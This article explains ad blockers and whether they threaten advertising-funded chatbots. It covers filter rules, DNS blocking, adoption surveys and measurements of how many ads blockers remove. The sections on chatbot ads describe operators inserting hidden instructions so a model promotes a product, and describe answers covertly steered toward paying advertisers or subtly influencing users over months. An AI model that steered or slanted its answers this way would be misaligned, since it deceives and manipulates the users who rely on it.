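# Ad Blocking and Advertising-Funded AI Assistants: Adoption, Local Filters and the Viability of Free Chatbots

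## What ad blockers do and why they matter to free chatbots

An ad blocker is software that stops advertisements from loading or hides them after they load. It may run as an extension (a small add-on program) in a web browser, as an app on a phone, or on a device that handles a whole household's internet traffic. Most blockers rely on filter lists, which are sets of rules for identifying ads. Volunteers or companies keep these lists up to date. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates Peter Lowe's list to 1997 and EasyList, still among the most common, to 2005. Adblock Plus, the first mainstream extension to use filter lists, followed in 2006.

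Chatbots are a much newer place for ads. Microsoft put them into its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Users on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, may see them. OpenAI says the reason is the cost of the extensive infrastructure needed to keep those plans fast and reliable. An ad that never appears on a screen earns the operator little or nothing, so whether advertising can pay for free answers depends partly on how many people remove ads.

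### How an ad reaches a page, and where a blocker can stop it

Suppose Bellgrain, an invented flour brand, pays to reach people who are about to bake, and someone opens a pizza recipe on an ordinary website. The browser first fetches the page from the site's own server. Code in the page then makes the browser send a second request to an ad server, which another company usually runs. The ad server picks Bellgrain's banner and sends it back. A script inserts the banner into the page as an element, one of the nested boxes that make up any web page, and the browser draws it next to the recipe. This is a display ad, a visual unit separate from the content.

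An ad blocker can stop an ad by blocking the browser's request for it. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study of ad blockers in Google's Chrome browser, describes how the extension compares each request with a list of rules and blocks any request that matches one. A visit to a news site sets off requests to the site's own servers (the first party) and to those of its partners (third parties), and the ads typically come from the partners. In Manifest V3, Chrome's newer extension system, the browser itself compares requests with rules that the extension supplies in advance.

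The rules are short. Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* gives examples such as `/ads/banner*.gif`, where the asterisk stands for any run of characters, so the rule still works when the site renames banner123 to banner456. Shorter patterns block more, including things the user wanted. For example, a rule that names only the site's address blocks the articles along with the banners.

Some ads are part of the page's own code, so there is no separate request to block. Adblock Plus uses element hiding filters for these. The rule `##.ad-banner` hides every element with the class name "ad-banner". Other rules pick out an element by its position, the elements inside it or the text it contains. The ad may well have loaded by then, but the browser doesn't display it.

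The last place to block an ad comes earlier than both. Before a device can contact any server, it has to look up the server's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), a kind of directory for the internet. Pi-hole, a free program that a household can run on its own network, takes over this lookup. *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), which uses Pi-hole to keep students off chatbots during exams, explains that the program checks the requested name against its blocklist, returns a dead address such as 0.0.0.0 if the name is there, and otherwise answers normally. A device that receives the dead address can't reach the ad server, so the ad doesn't load.

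AdGuard, a company that sells ad blockers, points out that apps make DNS lookups too, so DNS filtering can block ads inside phone apps, which a browser extension cannot do. However, a DNS filter can only allow or refuse a whole domain. If a company sends its ads from the same domain as the service itself (first-party delivery), refusing the domain breaks the service. Google, Facebook and Amazon typically deliver their ads this way, according to Ad-Shield's *Can Adblockers Block Ads in ChatGPT and Other LLM Chat Apps?* (2026).

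### Four ways a chatbot can carry advertising

Now the same cook asks a chatbot how to make pizza dough instead of visiting the recipe site, and Bellgrain pays the chatbot's operator for advertising. That advertising could take several forms, and a filter would have to look for something different in each.

A **sponsored unit** is a labelled ad shown separately from the chatbot's answer, such as a box below a recipe with the word "Ad" and a picture of Bellgrain's pizza flour. A filter has to recognise the box by its class name, its place on the page or its label, and can ignore the recipe. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) describes labelled units below the answers in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Element hiding works here even under first-party delivery, because the rule acts on the page regardless of where the ad came from. It does not work in the ChatGPT phone app, because a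 browser extension cannot access the app's interface.

**A recognisable network call.** The chat window fetches Bellgrain's ad from a server that exists only to supply ads. A sponsored unit can also arrive this way, since "sponsored unit" describes how the ad looks and "network call" describes how it is delivered. The filter has to recognise only the server's address, whatever the ad looks like, so a DNS filter could also block the ad inside a phone app. An operator can prevent this kind of blocking with first-party delivery, in which the ad comes from the same domain as the recipe. Ad-Shield wrote in March 2026 that ChatGPT appeared to be using first-party delivery.

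An **in-text ad** is part of the recipe itself: "Use a strong flour. Bellgrain's pizza flour gives the light, blistered crust that home bakers are after." Research papers call this a generated native ad, and Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) train models to locate such passages in an answer. An operator can produce one quite easily. AdGuard's *Fighting fire with fire* (2023) shows the simplest way, which is to attach a hidden instruction to the user's question telling the model to mention the product.

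*AdSteer* (2026) adds advertising by changing a language model's probabilities as it generates an answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step *t* it has a probability distribution *P*ₜ over the possible next tokens. The system first finds the ads most relevant to the question, then picks the steps at which a mention may enter. At those steps it replaces *P*ₜ with a distribution *P*ₜ′ that favours the advertiser's tokens, and a bias *b*ₜ > 0 sets how strongly it favours them. At every other step *P*ₜ′ = *P*ₜ, so the model generates the rest of the answer with its ordinary probabilities.

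Either way, Bellgrain's sentence reaches the cook in the same stream and paragraph as the kneading instructions. The browser doesn't request it separately or show it in its own box, so a filter has to recognise the promotion from its wording. This is difficult because an honest recipe may also name a brand of flour. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), an early attempt at such a detector, found advertising-like language in ordinary answers from YouChat and Copilot, especially where the chatbot had reused text from a brand's own website.

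AdGuard's 2023 article describes three ways to keep ads out of chatbot answers. The user's software could pass the finished answer to a second, "clean" model to remove the promotion. This works however the ad got in, but requires an extra model request for every question. The software could instead add a no-ads instruction to the user's question. This avoids the extra request but is less reliable, because the operator can guard against it and it doesn't affect ad text that the operator inserts afterwards. Or the user could forbid ads at the start of the conversation and repeat the instruction whenever it falls out of the model's limited context. AdGuard preferred the clean-up model, and speculated that a small purpose-built one would be more efficient. Such a model would be a local filter if it ran on the user's own laptop or phone.

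An advertiser can pay to steer a chatbot's answer. Suppose a cook asks which flour to buy, and the chatbot lists three in the same even tone, with Bellgrain first because Bellgrain paid. Felix Simon's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes the same practice with a coffee brand and places it at the hidden end of a spectrum that starts with the obvious banner. The list need not contain any promotional wording, and Bellgrain might have come first without paying. To detect the influence, a filter would have to compare this answer with the one the model would have given without the payment, and only the operator can produce that second answer.

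Steered answers may not come at all. Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute, thinks they are less likely than open advertising, since many countries prohibit undisclosed advertising and the backlash could be severe. OpenAI (2026) says that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". But Ines Zelch, a co-author of the Heineking paper, suggests in Adblock Plus' report that a chatbot could influence its users more subtly, over weeks or months, without ever naming a product.

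### The argument that blockers will defeat ad-funded chatbots

The case against the advertising model runs as follows.

1. Many people block ads.
2. For someone who uses an ad blocker, it removes most display ads.
3. A small model on the user's own device could do the same to in-text ads.
4. So a free chatbot cannot live on advertising.

Premises 2 and 3 are about one person who has a blocker, while the conclusion is about the operator's income from all users. To connect them, we have to multiply the share of users who have a blocker by the share of ads each blocker removes. As a made-up example, if 30% of users had a blocker, each blocker removed 90% of its user's ads, and everyone would otherwise get the same number of ads, then blocking would remove 27% of all ads. A blocker can therefore remove most display ads for its user even if blocking doesn't remove most display ads overall.

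Premise 3 also combines several claims. The model must find the promotion without cutting honest advice, be small enough to run on an ordinary device, and get the answer before the user reads it. People must then install it. At least one firm, Fastino, has tried this. Its *LLM Ad Blocker* is a Chrome extension that runs a small language model on the device to find and hide promotion in chatbot answers. The extension's Chrome store page listed 46 users. The premise covers only in-text ads, not steered answers.

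AdGuard's *ChatGPT might be getting ads soon*, written before ChatGPT had any ads, called the idea that blockers would be helpless against chatbot advertising "simply wrong". The company expected product cards outside the answer to be easy to block, and had already written rules for the ones on Perplexity, an AI search engine. Blocking ads blended into the answer would require a language model to detect them, which AdGuard considered more complicated but feasible, and it published a demonstration.

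*The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson*, a TechRadar article by Cornelius Witt, argues that users revolt faster than platforms expect. Witt leads communications for Adblock Plus and AdBlock at eyeo, the company that makes both. Extensions aimed specifically at ChatGPT's ads appeared within weeks. Witt says more than a billion people block ads, after years in which developers answered every technical countermeasure with one of their own. But the article does not conclude that ad blocking will make free chatbots unviable. It grants that chatbots can put advertising inside the answer, an option that websites never had, and objects mainly that doing so would lose users' trust. It also says that the old fight over ad blocking ended in a rough settlement that left the web with a working ad economy.

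Both companies have a stake in this. AdGuard sells blockers. eyeo makes them and also runs Acceptable Ads, a programme that lets certain ads through Adblock Plus in exchange for payment, so it already makes money from the kind of settlement Witt recommends. Ad-Shield has the opposite interest, since it helps publishers recover advertising revenue lost to blockers. It nonetheless agrees that anyone with an ordinary browser extension can remove ChatGPT's current web ads. It disagrees with AdGuard about in-text ads, calling the use of a second model to rewrite answers speculative because running another model over every answer would be slow and, at scale, prohibitively expensive.

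Many people expect the ads to succeed anyway. In *Ads are inevitable in AI, and that's okay*, published in Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan argues that a flat subscription charges everyone the same, although one person's conversation with a chatbot may be worth a fortune and another's almost nothing. Advertising is the only method Krishnan knows of that would collect vastly different sums from each. Krishnan thinks it would be bad for operators to alter the answers themselves, and doubts they could do so without spoiling the product. One reader suggested avoiding the ads without a filter, by buying a graphics processor and running a local model instead once they arrive.

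The venture capital firm a16z expects the early ads to resemble the sponsored links in Google's search results. One of its examples is ingredients for recipes, which is more or less Bellgrain's case. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, the market research company Forrester predicts that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for a free service, as they did with search. It says this will depend on how easily people can ignore the ads, how much they care about privacy, and whether they believe the answers are unbiased.

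## Surveys and counts of how many people block ads

Recent worldwide estimates of the share of internet users who block ads range from about 18% to 52%. They differ mostly because the companies behind them measured different things, such as whether a person has ever installed an ad blocker, whether the person uses one now, or whether an office network removes ads without the staff knowing.

### eyeo's count of a billion users

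In the newest large count, *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026), eyeo estimates that 1.1 billion people used an ad blocker in the fourth quarter of 2025, with 448 million users on desktop and 629 million on mobile. The company compiled the total from figures for individual products, including Opera's financial statements, data published by the browser maker Brave, AdGuard's internal statistics and eyeo's own records. It filled some of the gaps with market-share estimates and, for some companies, estimated the split between desktop and mobile users.

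eyeo counts anyone who "explicitly took action" to use a product that offers ad blocking. The product can be an extension, a browser, an app, a DNS filter or a VPN, a service that routes a device's traffic through its own servers. Read literally, this includes a person who picked such a browser and never turned the blocking on. It leaves out an office worker whose employer filters the network.

eyeo says the total has grown by 13% since its 2023 report. The number of mobile users rose by 27%, while the number of desktop users fell by 4%. User numbers grew by 23% in low- and middle-income countries and fell by 14% in richer ones. eyeo attributes the growth in poorer countries to people who want to save on mobile data and load pages faster over slow networks.

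Some of these percentages don't fit the earlier counts. In 2023 eyeo announced 912 million users, which Backlinko's *Ad Blocker Usage and Demographic Statistics*, a marketing website's compilation, divides into 416 million on desktop and 496 million on mobile. The increase on mobile from 496 million to 629 million is 27%, as reported. But the change on desktop from 416 million to 448 million is a rise of 8%, not a fall of 4%, and the total rose by 18%, not 13%. eyeo must have used different starting figures for desktop and the total, but it doesn't say which. I would treat desktop blocking as roughly flat and only the mobile growth as clearly large.

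The report also gives a figure of 30% for the share of all internet users who block ads, which cannot come from the same count. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimates that 6 billion people were online in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ITU's Facts and Figures 2025 report*, and 1.1 billion is about 18% of that. The 30% almost certainly comes from GWI, a global consumer survey company, whose result for the second quarter of 2025 was 29.5%, according to Backlinko.

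Backlinko calculates 29.5% of everyone online, gets 1.77 billion ad-blocking users, and lists that number in a table directly below the 912 million for 2023. This makes it look as if ad blocking nearly doubled in two years, but most of the increase comes from the change in method.

### How the count has changed since 2015

The usual figure in 2015 came from PageFair and Adobe's *The cost of ad blocking* (2015), which estimated 198 million monthly users of ad blockers, or 6% of the world's internet population, up 41% in a year. PageFair sold publishers tools for coping with ad blockers. Because ad blockers regularly download fresh copies of their filter lists, PageFair started with the number of EasyList downloads and corrected it for how often the software checks for updates. It then calibrated the result against the user numbers for Adblock Plus in the Chrome and Firefox extension stores.

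Only 1.6% of the ad-blocking traffic that PageFair saw came from mobile devices. In *Who are the biggest ad blockers?*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) wrote in Fortune that it was "still early days in the ad block wars".

PageFair's next report added phones to the count. It covered mobile browsers that block ads themselves and found 45 of them (Fortune, 2016). Including phones also changed the figures for earlier years. PageFair and Adobe had reported 121 million users for January 2014, but Backlinko's table, which draws on later reports, gives 240 million for the same quarter. eyeo's chart divides that 240 million into 142 million on desktop and 99 million on mobile. The growth from 198 million to 1.1 billion therefore reflects both new users and a wider definition.

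A second change came in 2023, when eyeo raised its estimate by 20% to allow for blockers that do not rely on EasyList, according to Ad-Shield's *Adblocking* (2025). Blockthrough's *2021 PageFair Adblock Report* (2021), which put desktop users at 257 million at the end of 2020, had left these blockers out of its estimates and called them the "dark matter of adblocking". Without the 20% increase, the 912 million would be 760 million, slightly below the 764 million in Backlinko's table for early 2020. The apparent growth over those three years may therefore come more from the correction than from new users.

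### Why the number of users rises while the share falls

eyeo says that the global blocking rate has fallen because the number of internet users has grown faster than the number of ad-blocker users. This is easy to see with made-up numbers. Say that 37 of 100 internet users block ads. Another 50 people come online, and 8 of them block ads. There are now 45 blockers among 150 people, so the number of blockers has risen by about a fifth while the rate has dropped from 37% to 30%.

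eyeo's chart shows the global ad-blocking rate falling from 37.0% in 2021 to 30.0% in 2025. It also has a line for low- and middle-income countries and one for higher-income countries. Over the same period, the highest of the three lines falls from 38.4% to 30.5% and the lowest from 33.4% to 28.8%. The global rate must be the middle line because it is an average of the two groups' rates. In both years it is about 70% of the way from the lowest rate to the highest, so the highest line must belong to the group with about 70% of the users. That can only be the low- and middle-income countries, which makes the lowest line the rate for higher-income countries.

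eyeo's explanation doesn't account for the whole fall, though. Its counts were 820 million users at the end of 2021 and about 1.08 billion at the end of 2025. If 820 million people were 37% of the internet, the internet had 2.2 billion users. If 1.08 billion were 30%, it had 3.6 billion. The internet would have had to grow by more than 60% in four years, while the ITU's estimate grew by only about 4% between 2024 and 2025. The rising number is a count of products in use and the falling share comes from a survey, so one can't explain the other by simple division.

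The survey share may have fallen simply because fewer people say they block ads in some large countries, most importantly China. GWI's rate for China fell from 43.2% in the third quarter of 2022 to 38.5% a year later, according to Exploding Topics, and Backlinko puts it at 33.7% in 2025. The rate in the United States hardly changed, from 32.2% in early 2024 to 32.5% in 2025. The mix of respondents may also have changed, since GWI's age breakdown for 2025 includes people over 65 and the one for 2024 stops at 64.

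In some rich countries the decline began much earlier. AudienceProject, a marketing technology company, surveyed more than 14,000 people in seven countries in 2020, and 41% of its American respondents said they used an ad blocker, down from 52% in 2016. Digiday's *'The inevitable maturation of the industry'* took this as a sign that desktop ad blocking was past its peak. AudienceProject's British figure fell from 47% to 36% over the same years. Backlinko extends that British series to 2025 with GWI's figure of 28.5%, which makes the decline look longer than it was, because GWI's British rate was already 28.6% a year earlier.

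### Rates by country

eyeo lists blocking rates for 54 countries. The United States has 33%, Germany 31% and the United Kingdom 27%. Indonesia is highest at 41%, followed by Vietnam at 39%. Japan, at 15%, and Ghana, at 9%, are at the bottom.

The report is inconsistent about where these rates come from. A note under the table credits GWI's survey data, but the methodology pages describe traffic data from Blockthrough, a company that helps publishers earn money from visitors who block ads. The difference is large, because traffic data records what happens when a page loads rather than what people say about themselves.

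The figures in eyeo's table appear to come from GWI. GWI's 2025 results, as Backlinko lists them, are 32.5% for the United States, 31.5% for Germany and 40.1% for Indonesia, all within a point of eyeo's table. Vietnam differs most among the top countries, by about four points. Blockthrough's traffic data showed much lower rates when it last appeared separately. MediaPost's *Desktop Ad-Blocking Creeps Up, PageFair Reports* gives its 2021 rates as 19% for the United States, 18% for the United Kingdom and 20% for Canada, where eyeo's table has 33%, 27% and 33%. The methodology text also mentions separate rates for desktop and other devices, but the table has none, so that text was probably left over from an earlier edition. Until eyeo clears this up, "33% of Americans" is best read as the share who say they use an ad blocker at least sometimes.

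### What other companies found

GWI's 2025 figure of 29.5% combines frequent and occasional users. EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* cites GWI research in which 21% of consumers worldwide use an ad blocker regularly and another 11% use one occasionally. About a third of the users in GWI's total are therefore occasional users, who see at least some of the ads that regular users block.

YouGov, another survey company, reports the highest figure. According to EMARKETER, YouGov's January 2024 data show that 52% of consumers in 48 markets have installed or used an ad blocker, and 45% in the United States. Across the 48 markets, a quarter of respondents have a blocker only in their web browser, 11% only on their mobile device and 9% on both, while 7% use one that somebody else installed. YouGov's question also covers anti-tracking software, which stops companies from following people between websites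 but doesn't necessarily remove ads. Several of its samples lean towards people who are online a lot. In India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, YouGov surveyed only city dwellers. Its categories add up to 43% for India, compared with 25% in eyeo's table.

WARC, a research company for the advertising industry, also gives a figure of 1.1 billion, as a forecast for 2026. Storyboard18's *Dark traffic to hit 1.1 billion users in 2026 significantly affecting advertisers* (2025) shows that WARC took it from Ad-Shield. The forecast covers only people behind strict blockers, which remove website analytics and other tools along with the ads. Ad-Shield put their number at 976 million in 2025. eyeo's 1.1 billion covers both strict and mild blockers, so the match is a coincidence.

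Ad-Shield based its estimates on its own measurements and other companies' figures. For 2024, it multiplied 5.5 billion internet users by 21%, GWI's figure for regular use of ad blockers, and then by 75%, the share of blocked traffic on its customers' sites that came from strict blockers. This gave 866 million people. For 2025, it used 5.56 billion internet users and raised the strict-blocker share to 79%. Its total of 976 million implies that about 22% of internet users regularly block ads. For the years before 2024, it worked backwards from its later measurements and adjusted other companies' totals, so the 49% growth it reports over three years depends heavily on adjustments that Ad-Shield chose.

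| Source | Figure | Whom it covers | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2024 | 52% worldwide, 45% in the US | People who have installed or used ad-blocking or anti-tracking software | Survey |
| GWI, 2025, in Backlinko | 29.5% worldwide, 32.5% in the US | People who block ads at least sometimes | Survey |
| GWI, in EMARKETER | 21% worldwide | People who block ads regularly | Survey |
| Blockthrough, 2021, in MediaPost | 21% overall, 19% in the US | Page views on 9,453 websites | Detection on the page |
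| eyeo, late 2025 | 1.1 billion, about 18% of people online | People who chose a product that offers blocking | User numbers of products |
| Ad-Shield, 2025 | 976 million, about 18% of people online | People behind strict blockers, whether or not they chose them | Detection, combined with GWI's rate |

### Why the figures differ

Mara, an invented office worker, has Adblock Plus on her laptop and an ordinary browser on her phone, and her employer's network refuses to look up the addresses of ad servers. GWI would record her as a blocker because she uses one at least sometimes, and eyeo would count her under desktop. A website that tests its visitors for ad blocking would detect it on her laptop, and on her phone at work but not at home. Her colleague Tom has never installed a blocker. He would answer no in a survey, and eyeo's definition excludes him, but Ad-Shield would count him.

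Some people also misreport in surveys whether they use an ad blocker. In 2016 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade association, commissioned a survey of about 1,300 computer users and 200 mobile users in the United States. Nieman Lab (2016) reported that 40% thought they were using an ad blocker, but the figure fell to 26% after the researchers asked them to confirm its name. Many of the others had only a pop-up blocker in their browser or antivirus software, according to MarTech's *Does the IAB's first ad-blocking study provide the "missing stat?"*. Nieman Lab also suggested that GWI's mobile figures may include people who think they "block" an ad when they tap the small × to close it.

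Many people also block ads without knowing it. Ad-Shield surveyed 2,616 people who were using strict blockers, and 1,070 did not know that ads might be missing from the sites they visited. It concluded that 57% of these users had never chosen to block ads, though this is partly an inference, because Ad-Shield included everyone who did not know what an ad blocker was. Such people would still answer no to GWI and YouGov, which lowers survey figures, while confusion over pop-up blockers raises them.

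Tests on the page avoid both problems. A script on the website asks the browser to fetch a "bait" address that filter lists are known to block. If something interrupts the request, the site counts the visitor as using an ad blocker. The test also detects network filters that the visitor doesn't know about. But it can miss blockers whose rules don't cover the bait, and it only measures people who visit participating sites.

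Analytics software can also undercount ad blocking because some visitors block the software itself. *Is Ad Blocking 10% Higher Than Commonly Measured?* (2018) analyzed traffic to a single website during two weeks when its statistics address was missing from EasyPrivacy, a filter list that blocks analytics. Over a quarter of the desktop visitors with an ad blocker used that list, so ordinary analytics software would have missed them. The true blocking rate on desktop was 37%, but the usual software would have reported 27%. One site can't give a general correction, but this error always makes the measured rate too low.

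IAB Canada (2016) worked with the measurement company comScore to try to combine a survey with a direct count. The researchers checked which desktop browsers had a blocking extension installed, then surveyed 1,917 adults and weighted the answers so that desktop blocker use matched what they had observed. For phones they had only the survey answers.

Estimates also depend on whether a study counts people, households or page views. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017), a computer science paper, cites measurements from internet providers' own traffic, including a rate of 22% among the most active users of a European provider in 2015 and an earlier study that found Adblock Plus on at least one device in 10% to 18% of households. The household figure counts a home in full even if one laptop blocks ads and four phones do not. Counting page views gives heavy users more weight. If three people in ten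 have a blocker and each opens twice as many pages as the others, they account for 46% of page views. The share of page views would matter more to an operator that shows ads next to individual answers.

Browsers with built-in ad blocking can change the totals by hundreds of millions. One of them, UC Browser, is popular in India and China and had more than half a billion users when Nieman Lab wrote about it. A ban in India cost it a sizeable share of its users, enough to shift the worldwide figure, but Blockthrough still ranked it as the most widely used mobile ad blocker in 2021. Brave, which blocks ads by default, passed 100 million monthly users in October 2025.

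The wording of a survey can also change the estimate substantially. When YouGov asked people in 17 markets about blocking ads while streaming, 18% said they always did and 31% said sometimes. The share who block ads is therefore 18% or 49%, depending on whether "sometimes" counts.

### Who blocks ads

Men block ads more than women in every age group that GWI surveys. In 2025 the gap was widest among people aged 16 to 24, with 34.1% of men and 24.7% of women saying they used a blocker. The rate among men over 65 was nearly as high as among the youngest men, at 31.7%. American data is less consistent. AudienceProject found that 49% of men and 33% of women used a blocker in 2020, but EMARKETER estimated 27.2% for both in 2021.

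The type of website makes a bigger difference. AdExchanger's *Adobe And PageFair Release A Sobering Ad-Block Report* reported in 2015 that a gaming site could lose as much as half of its ad space, while some other publishers would barely be affected. In Ad-Shield's 2025 data, strict blockers account for 34% of traffic on gaming sites and 30% on technology sites, compared with an average of 18% across all categories. A chatbot with a young, technical audience might be closer to the gaming sites than to the average, but none of the general surveys can show whether it is.

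In *To block or not to block?*, de Gregorio, Chinchanachokchai and Fox (2024) surveyed 299 American internet users. Among those without an ad blocker, concern about privacy and using the internet on a phone both predicted a stronger intention to install one, while desktop use predicted a weaker intention. This is weak evidence that ad blocking will rise on phones, because the sample was small and the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, but it fits the direction of eyeo's count.

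### Who gains from a large number

Almost all the large estimates of ad blocking come from companies that sell something related to it. For example, each additional user adds to the audience that eyeo can sell through Acceptable Ads. In its report, eyeo calls ad-blocker users "demographically attractive" and describes them as keen shoppers. It also does business with publishers through Blockthrough, which it bought. Frank Einecke, its chief executive at the time, told AdExchanger that eyeo was not in the ad-blocking industry and that its work was "ad filtering".

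A high estimate of ad blocking also makes the market for Ad-Shield's recovery software look large. Co-founder Dustin Cha told an industry podcast that the company began with an ad blocker, which drew a couple of hundred thousand downloads in a few days (PPC Land, 2026). Cha now puts blocked traffic at between 10% and 30% of all web traffic, a range wide enough to include almost every figure in the table, but not YouGov's.

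Each company also describes the users in a way that suits its product. eyeo counts only people who took action to block ads, and says that more than 400 million of them, over a third of its total, accept certain ads. Ad-Shield says that most strict blocking happens without the user's choice, which makes restoring the ads sound less like overriding anybody's wishes. It also says that Acceptable Ads reach none of these people. This doesn't make either count false, but it is hard to tell from them how many people deliberately block all ads.

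### Which figure to use

The best figure for the share of people who block ads at least sometimes is GWI's, about 30% worldwide and 33% in the United States. It is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how many people have a working ad blocker. In the IAB's check, only 26 of every 40 people who thought they had one were right, and the same ratio would reduce 30% to about 20%. That check was done in the United States ten years ago, so it only shows how large the error could be. YouGov's 52% comes from a looser question, and I wouldn't use it to estimate lost ads.

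Regular use is closer to 20% of internet users. GWI's figure of 21% matches Blockthrough's 21% of page views and is slightly higher than the 18% implied by eyeo's count. These three sources cover different people and years, so their agreement is partly luck. Ad-Shield's result is similar because it uses GWI's figure. A range of 15% to 25% seems fair.

On desktop computers in rich countries the rate is higher, at roughly 30%. For the United States, Blockthrough estimates 27%, YouGov's answers add up to 32% for web browsers, and AudienceProject's survey found 37% in 2020. The same AudienceProject survey found 29% in Britain. I would allow for a range of 25% to 40%, with the upper end for technical audiences and sites whose analytics miss some visitors.

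Estimates of ad blocking on phones in the United States range from 15% (AudienceProject) to 22% (Blockthrough, which counts phones, tablets and televisions together). These figures mostly cover ads on web pages. For a chatbot's phone app, the useful figure is the share of people who have a DNS filter or VPN that blocks ads, but no survey here measures that separately.

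## Measurements of which ads a blocker removes

The blocking rate measures how many people block ads. How much advertising those people avoid depends on the removal rate, which is the share of ads that a blocker removes for its user. Only a few researchers have counted ads to measure the removal rate. Most have counted blocked requests, saved data or filter rules that match something.

### How to read a filter rule

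Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, studied how EasyList grows and how much of it does any work. One of the rules they quote is

`||betrad.com^$third-party`

The two vertical bars tie the rule to the start of a domain name, so it covers betrad.com and every subdomain, such as c.betrad.com. The caret stands for a separator, meaning a slash, a question mark or the end of the address, so the rule doesn't match an unrelated site called betrad.community. Everything after the dollar sign is a condition. Here `third-party` limits the rule to requests from other companies' pages, so a news site can't load a script from betrad.com, but betrad.com's own pages still work.

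An element-hiding rule has a different shape. For the recipe site with Bellgrain's banner, someone might write

`recipes.example##.sidebar > .sponsored`

The name before the `##` restricts the rule to that site. The part after it selects any element of the class "sponsored" directly inside an element of the class "sidebar". The rule hides Bellgrain's banner in the side column but leaves an element of the class "sponsored" in the middle of the recipe.

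Exception rules, which begin with `@@`, cancel a network rule that would otherwise block too much. For each request, a typical blocker checks the exceptions first, then the network rules, and lets the request through if nothing matches. In February 2019 EasyList had 33,703 network rules, 31,389 element-hiding rules and 6,125 exceptions, for a total of 71,217.

### Who keeps EasyList current

Rick Petnel started EasyList, which has been kept in a public code repository on GitHub since 2009. Anyone can propose a rule there or on the list's forum, which has more than 6,000 members, but Snyder and colleagues found that the five most active contributors made 77% of all changes. Half of the updates came within about 70 minutes of the previous one.

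Over nine years, contributors added 124,615 rules to the list and removed 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. To measure how many rules were still in use, the researchers visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the most popular sites on the web, and half were chosen at random from the next million or so. The researchers recorded every request without blocking any, then checked the requests against that day's list. Only 4,038 of the network and exception rules, just under 10%, matched a request during the study.

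Some old, broad rules match very often. The rule `.com/ads/$image,object,subdocument`, which dates from 2010, matched 748,330 times. Of the 2,202 rules that contributors added during the study, only 208 matched anything, and those matched about a tenth as often as the older ones. So a few thousand rules do most of the blocking on the sites in the sample. However, the crawler didn't log in to any site, and the count left out element-hiding rules, which make up 44% of the list. A rule that never matched in the crawl may also be the only one that works on a site outside the sample, such as a local newspaper's.

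Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, tested whether ad-blocking rules become less effective with age. They saved copies of the 5,000 most popular sites every day for 120 days in 2017 and checked whether each rule that had matched on a site still matched as the rule aged. The share of rules that still matched fell by 0.13% a day, or roughly 10% over 75 days, and then levelled off, although they had much less data for older rules. They think the obvious explanation is that websites and advertisers respond to new rules.

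Snyder and colleagues saw no such response across advertisers in general, but they did find about 2,000 individual evasions. In 1,612 of them, the same file moved to a new domain, as when the betrad.com script moved to c.evidon.com. In others, advertisers removed the banner's dimensions or the word "ad" from an address. Ordinary redesigns may account for part of the decay that Drazner and colleagues measured, since a rule also stops matching when a site drops an ad for its own reasons. Either way, a 10% decay in 75 days is slow for a list that volunteers update many times a day.

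### Crawls with and without a blocker

Ad removal is naturally measured by loading the same page twice, once with a blocker and once without. The early crawls that did this compared the amount of data transferred rather than the ads removed. *Ad-blocking* (2017) reports data savings of about 25% to 34% for every blocker except Ghostery, which blocked nothing by default. *Demystifying content-blockers* (2020) compares Ghostery, Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin on the 100,000 most popular sites. uBlock Origin blocked slightly more than the other two, partly because those two let some ads through.

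A blocker that saves a third of the data may remove a different share of the ads, because photographs, video and the site's own code make up much of a page and the blocker leaves them in place. Removing every ad could reduce a page's size by only a quarter.

Pujol and colleagues analysed household traffic from a large European internet provider and found that EasyList matched 56% of ad-related requests and EasyPrivacy 35%, according to the summary in *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019). Pujol and colleagues used the filter lists themselves to decide which requests were ad-related, so the total excludes ads that no list covered, and 56% is not a removal rate. The study by Drazner and colleagues has the same limitation, which they acknowledge. Measuring what a blocker misses requires a way to recognise ads without relying on the lists.

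### What Manifest V3 cost in blocking power

A 2025 experiment in Chrome measured which ads blockers removed in order to test Manifest V3, the browser's newer system for extensions. Under the older Manifest V2, an extension could inspect each request as it happened and use its own code to decide whether to block it. Manifest V3 guarantees each extension room for 30,000 ready-made rules, less than half the length of the EasyList filter list, and the makers of ad blockers warned that their products would get worse.

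The researchers ran ten copies of Chrome side by side. One had no blocker, four had the older versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, four had the newer versions, and the last had all four newer blockers at once. Each copy visited the same 1,000 popular ad-funded sites, accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down. A separate extension counted the ad slots by watching the auctions in which sites sell them, so the count didn't rely on a filter list. Its counts correlated closely (0.90) with the researchers' hand counts from 100 screenshots. They repeated the experiment five times and got usable results for 924 sites.

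The older blockers removed an average of 1.46 ads per home page and the newer ones 1.42, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). The newer versions blocked slightly more trackers per site (16.3 versus 14.5). The difference users would notice is that the newer blockers left a blank space where an ad had been in about a fifth of the screenshots, while the older ones never did.

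Snyder and colleagues' results suggest why a limit of 30,000 rules does so little damage. If only about 4,000 network and exception rules were used across 10,000 sites, a blocker can drop most of the list and lose almost nothing. Any loss should appear on obscure sites that depend on rare rules. The Chrome researchers also found no loss in two extra samples of less popular sites, but each had fewer than 200 sites. They used a European address, where privacy law tends to reduce advertising, and tested only home pages.

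Manifest V3 may also slow updates, because much of the list ships inside the extension and a new rule may have to wait for a new version. Adblock Plus has worked around this by sending out only the changes to its lists. At the decay rate that Drazner and colleagues measured, a week's delay would reduce matches by about 1% on average, but a large platform that rewrites its ad code every few days could get many more ads past a slow list.

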